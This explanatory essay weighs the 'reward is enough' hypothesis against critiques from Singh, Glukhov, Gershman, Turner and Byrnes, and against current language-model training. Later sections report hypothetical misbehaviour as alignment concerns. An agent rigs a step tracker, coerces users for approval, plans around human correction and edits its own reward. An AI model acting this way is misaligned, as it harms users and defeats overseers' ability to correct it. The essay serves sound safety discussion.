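Silver and colleagues argue that even a trivial reward can require general intelligence in a complicated world. Their example is an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognize pebbles, find its way to beaches, and learn how waves and tides move the stones. Later it could persuade people to help, or quarry rock and shape it into new pebbles.

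Singh and colleagues' bird seems to be a counterexample, because it ate hundreds of times more worms with the selected reward than with a reward only for worms. If the choice of reward makes this much difference, that choice explains part of the bird's success that reward maximization alone does not. Satinder Singh co-wrote both the paper about the bird and the paper about the pebbles.

Both papers are about limited agents, so we can't reconcile them by saying that one describes an ideal agent. Silver and colleagues say explicitly that their agents have limited memory and must act in real time, so a lion may attack while the agent is still deciding whether to run.

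The papers mean different things by reward. In the pebble example, reward defines the problem, and the hypothesis is about any agent that solves it well, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". The bird rewarded only for worms is bad at getting worms, so the hypothesis doesn't apply to it. The bird with the selected reward is much better at getting them. Silver and colleagues define an agent as the whole rule that turns its history into actions, so the selected reward is part of the agent, like its memory, and worms are still the reward that the hypothesis refers to.

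The two papers are therefore consistent, but a second claim by Silver and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the bird. They conjecture that agents that learn by trial and error will become intelligent in practice, and suggest that this "may be quite robust" to the choice of reward. Suppose the pebble collector can either pick up one pebble per step by hand, or spend 1,000 steps building a cart and then collect ten per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, collecting by hand is worth 100 and building the cart about 0.04, so even a perfect planner would never build it. With a discount factor of 0.999, the values are 1,000 and about 3,700, so building the cart is better.

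Even then, a learner that starts with random actions will almost never build a cart by accident. A reward for building things could lead it to build one, much as the reward for opening boxes prepared Singh and colleagues' agents for food that hadn't arrived yet. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee how quickly an agent will learn, and that the result depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and the agent's built-in biases. That concession covers the case of the bird, but it also means that "reward is enough" gives a designer little help in building a learner that works.

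Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, says that the designer supplies the intelligence that reward maximization lacks. Silver and colleagues' kitchen robot could maximize cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a person has to give the robot constraints and revise them whenever a parakeet or a toddler joins the household. Glukhov argues that the robot has to know beforehand not to kill, because it can't learn this by trial and error.

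This is a good argument that a simple reward won't produce the behaviour people want, but a weaker one about intelligence, because a robot that removed a whole family to keep the kitchen clean would need considerable abilities. Glukhov's point about the judge is more persuasive. "Cleanliness" covers floors, ovens, smells and wine glasses, so whoever evaluates it has to understand all of these. Even the pebble reward requires something that can recognize a round pebble and decide whether a factory-made one counts.

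Another essay with almost the same title, *Reward Is Not Enough*, gives the example of a songbird that learns partly by comparing its song with a standard built into its brain. If the bird got more reward for better singing, that reward would also influence when it practised and when it looked for food. A beginner would get little reward from singing and might give up, while an expert might sing when it should eat. One solution is a separate teaching signal that affects how the bird sings but not when. This is compatible with a single outer goal such as survival, but it suggests that a single internal reward may not train every part of a brain well.

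### Can reinforcement learning design reinforcement learners?

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that choosing a good internal reward is itself an ability that reward maximization could produce. Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, asks the broader question of whether reward could lead an agent to learn to design reinforcement learners. People can do this, so an artificial general intelligence should be able to as well. If no reward could lead an agent to acquire this skill, reward would not be enough for at least one kind of human intelligence.

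Demonstrating other skills one at a time doesn't settle the question, because once an agent has learned chess, one can still ask whether an agent could learn to design chess learners, and then whether one could learn to design the designers. Alexander therefore proposes an environment that rewards design in general. The agent must repeatedly write the code for a new agent, and the reward it receives is a score of how good that new agent is.

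Two rules of the environment block obvious shortcuts. First, the environment sets the number of keystrokes for each attempt at random, so that finishing early gains nothing. Otherwise, if a trivial design took 10 keystrokes and scored 1, while any better design took at least 100 keystrokes and scored at most 2, an agent could earn more by submitting the trivial one over and over. Second, the agent has to prove that its code always produces an action, because no program can check this for every possible piece of code, and a design that ran forever would stall the environment.

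The environment still needs a way to score agents, which brings back the problem of measuring intelligence. Alexander suggests trying existing measures such as Legg and Veness's approximation, but doubts that current learners would achieve anything dramatic.

Some evidence now makes it implausible that machines cannot design learners. According to the newsletter *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, David Silver has said that reinforcement learning discovered learning algorithms better than those people had designed. In a more limited case, the methods of Zheng's team adjust an agent's reward function until the agent does better at its task. But people built the outer search and chose the score it had to improve, so these results don't show that an agent would design learners while pursuing an unrelated reward, such as pebbles.

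### Where the explanation stops

An outer search needs its own objective, which raises the question of where that objective came from. Hamidi and Deacon trace animals' rewards to setpoints, and the setpoints to evolution. In their view, adding curiosity or empowerment to a machine only replaces one objective chosen by a person with another, and they call such an agent's standard of success "borrowed".

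Evolution would be a natural place to stop if it maximized something. Silver and colleagues say that, at an abstract level, one can understand it as maximizing fitness, measured by individual reproductive success. Hamidi and Deacon reply that selection for fitness is only half of how evolution works, and the other half produces variety. Species escape competition by finding new ways to live, and they change the environments that select them. A lineage only has to be good enough to survive, and grass and grasshoppers can both survive without either being better than the other. On this view, the persistence of life isn't a quantity that evolution maximizes.

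Alexander doubts there is a single number to maximize. Suppose a mutation makes an organism more fertile but less able to stand heat. If each mutant has three offspring and each ordinary organism has two, one mutant has 59,049 descendants in the tenth generation, compared with 1,024 for an ordinary organism. Then a heat wave kills all the mutants. Whether the first mutant was fitter depends on when we count its descendants. Averaging over possible futures would help, but somebody would still have to decide how far ahead to look. Alexander also asks whether 20 weak children are better than 3 strong ones, and doubts there is a standard answer.

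The evolutionary explanation of particular rewards is compatible with these arguments. Squirrels that found food rewarding left more descendants than squirrels that didn't, which can be true even if evolution has no ultimate goal. The arguments do imply that we should expect an animal's reward function to be better than the alternatives that happened to arise, but not optimal in Singh and colleagues' sense. They are a stronger objection to the idea that intelligence comes from reward maximization at every level, with evolution as the outermost maximizer, because if evolution has no objective, the outermost process doesn't maximize anything.

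Hamidi and Deacon trace the chain back past evolution as well, because evolution presupposes organisms that maintain and copy themselves. They end it with *autogenesis*, a theory in which one chemical process produces catalysts and another builds a container around them. Either process alone would exhaust itself, but together they can repair and reproduce the whole. Hamidi and Deacon see this as the simplest case of something acting on its own behalf. They admit that they haven't shown how anything similar happens in a brain, and that it would not by itself explain human agency.

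We can define intelligence even if this chain never ends, just as we can judge how well somebody plays chess without knowing why people enjoy it or why people exist. The chain is a problem only if reward is meant to explain intelligence completely, including where an agent's goals came from.

### Choosing what to want

The definition faces a more direct challenge if intelligence includes choosing goals as well as achieving them. Gershman suggests that the ability to invent new objectives may be an important part of human-like intelligence, and that the search for one ultimate objective may be misguided. Gershman also argues that natural selection explains little about how intelligent behaviour works, even though it may well have produced every form of biological intelligence.

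Gershman's examples of arbitrary goals include entries from *Guinness World Records*. In 2014 one man held the record for visiting the most pubs, with 46,495. In 2016, 4,000 people on a Bulgarian beach arranged themselves into a model of DNA. People pursue such goals with great determination and skill. A definition of intelligence based only on achieving goals would cover that skill but not the ability to invent the goals.

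Silver and colleagues can easily explain goals that serve another goal, since a pebble collector also has to invent goals such as building a cart. Visiting 46,495 pubs is harder to explain this way, though they could answer that it satisfies a broader reward for novelty or recognition. Gershman's own theory has a similar structure, because its agents don't choose their rule for selecting goals. If we model such an agent as a single decision problem with a larger state, choosing a goal becomes one more kind of action.

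That translation is less helpful when a choice changes what the agent finds rewarding. Gershman gives the example of having a baby, which can radically change what a person values. Suppose a couple values their present life at 10 and life with a child at 6, but as parents they would value their old life at 4 and life with the child at 12. A larger state can record which values they hold at each time, but it can't determine which values should decide. A reward function that favoured either set would assume an answer. Choosing goals can therefore fit the mathematics of reward maximization and still leave open which values to choose by, a question an intelligent person may have to face.

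### Whether agents pursue their reward

All these arguments assume that an agent trained with reward is trying to get reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes this for policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Training with reward doesn't automatically produce such an agent.

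The can-collecting robot that learned when to recharge shows that training an agent with reward need not make it want reward. The reward η appeared only in the rule that changed the robot's weight w, so if the company disconnects the reward after training, w stays the same and the robot goes on recharging. Nothing in the robot represents reward or looks for it.

More sophisticated agents may represent goals, but Turner argues that these goals will usually be about the world. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting away rubbish, each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognizing rubbish and walking to the bin. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward. By then it cares about rubbish, and it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons, so it has a reason not to press it.

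Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward, against the objection that it should because it selects agents for getting reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim. Selection for reward also favours any trait that correlates with getting it. If the goal in every training run is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red things just as strongly as agents that seek reward.

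Proofs that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward don't settle the matter either. They generally hold only if the agent tries every action again and again. Someone who has never tried cocaine hasn't learned how rewarding it is, and a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Turner's argument has limits. Singh and colleagues' birds plan with an explicit reward function, so they do maximize predicted reward. Turner also says that the essay doesn't cover agents that start from a trained language model. Such a model has learned about reward from text before reward training begins, so that training could strengthen its existing thoughts about reward. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. That suggests people care about something close to reward, at least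 with food.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent aims for from the measure of success that shapes those aims. Reward keeps changing what an animal wants because the animal goes on learning, whereas a program whose training has ended only pursues the aims it already has. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx takes the related view that reward signals are information about what is valuable to an agent, not the valuable thing itself.

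The reward-is-enough hypothesis can still hold, because an ability can serve the maximization of reward even if the agent never thinks about reward. But the ability serves that purpose only where the agent's aims and its reward coincide. An agent that has learned to seek red objects will still plan skilfully in a world where red objects bring no reward, so it remains intelligent although it is no longer maximizing reward.

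### Rewards from experience

Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, later considered where a useful reward should come from. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that language models depend too much on people judging an answer before anyone knows its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton propose *grounded rewards*, which measure what happens in the world. A report from somebody who has eaten a cake is grounded in this sense, unlike an expert's opinion of the recipe.

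In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton accept that a single fixed reward doesn't seem to suit an assistant that must follow many different instructions. They propose that a neural network build the reward from measurable signals, according to what the user wants. For a user who asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback on how satisfied they are is then used to adjust the combination. A footnote describes this as maximizing one overall objective, human feedback, by constructing an intrinsic reward function, and cites the early work of Barto, Singh and Chentanez. This is close to the optimal reward problem, with the user's approval in place of the fitness function.

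The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* criticizes Silver and Sutton for not explaining which observations should become rewards, or which signal should win when two conflict. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, goes further and argues that their plan would produce dangerous agents. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise forever. An agent rewarded for the user's approval could threaten the user into giving it. Byrnes argues that adjusting the mixture of a hundred such signals doesn't help if every possible mixture would lead to disaster when maximized.

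Silver and Sutton expect the feedback to correct mistakes. They argue that people would show concern long before an agent turned the Earth into paperclips, and that the reward would change in response, though they don't claim that this guarantees success. Byrnes agrees that this kind of correction works with present systems, but argues that a sufficiently capable agent would foresee the correction and plan around it as it would any other obstacle.

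Byrnes also points out that an agent's learned values can conflict with its reward function. Many people refuse addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drugs would be highly rewarding. Some people with an addiction deliberately change their own reward by taking naltrexone, which makes opioids less rewarding. Those are sensible choices for a person, but a designer would be alarmed if a machine edited its reward function for similar reasons. This is compatible with Turner's argument, but that argument offers limited comfort because an agent that doesn't pursue its reward may pursue something its designer never intended.

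Byrnes's argument depends on the agent being able to deceive and coerce people, so it has little bearing on weaker systems. The argument concerns safety and assumes that reinforcement learning can produce very capable agents, which is the kind of powerful AI Byrnes expects. Byrnes therefore disagrees with Silver and Sutton about whether anyone can choose a reward that leads to good ends, not about whether pursuing reward leads to intelligence.

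### What current training shows

Developers train the leading language models of 2026 in two broad stages. A model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it written by people. Reinforcement learning then makes some of its responses more likely, using rewards from human judges, other models, or programs that check mathematical answers and test code. Byrnes estimated in April 2025 that nearly all of language models' abilities came from the first stage, although the second was contributing more over time.

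This history shows that the most capable systems so far haven't relied on reward alone. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, which claims that reward would be enough, not that it is the only way to produce intelligence. Silver and colleagues argued that imitating human data can't be enough for an intelligence that has to pursue non-human goals in non-human environments. The second stage is partly an attempt to get past that limit. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

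The success of the second stage does not confirm the hypothesis either. A reward for correct mathematical answers directly rewards mathematical ability, the sort of case that Silver and colleagues exclude as trivial. Skills that nobody rewarded directly, such as checking one's own work, are better evidence, but a model may already have learned these from human text. AlphaZero is a clearer example because it learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward only for winning, though only within a board game. An agent that acquired language while collecting pebbles, without first learning from human writing, would be much stronger evidence.
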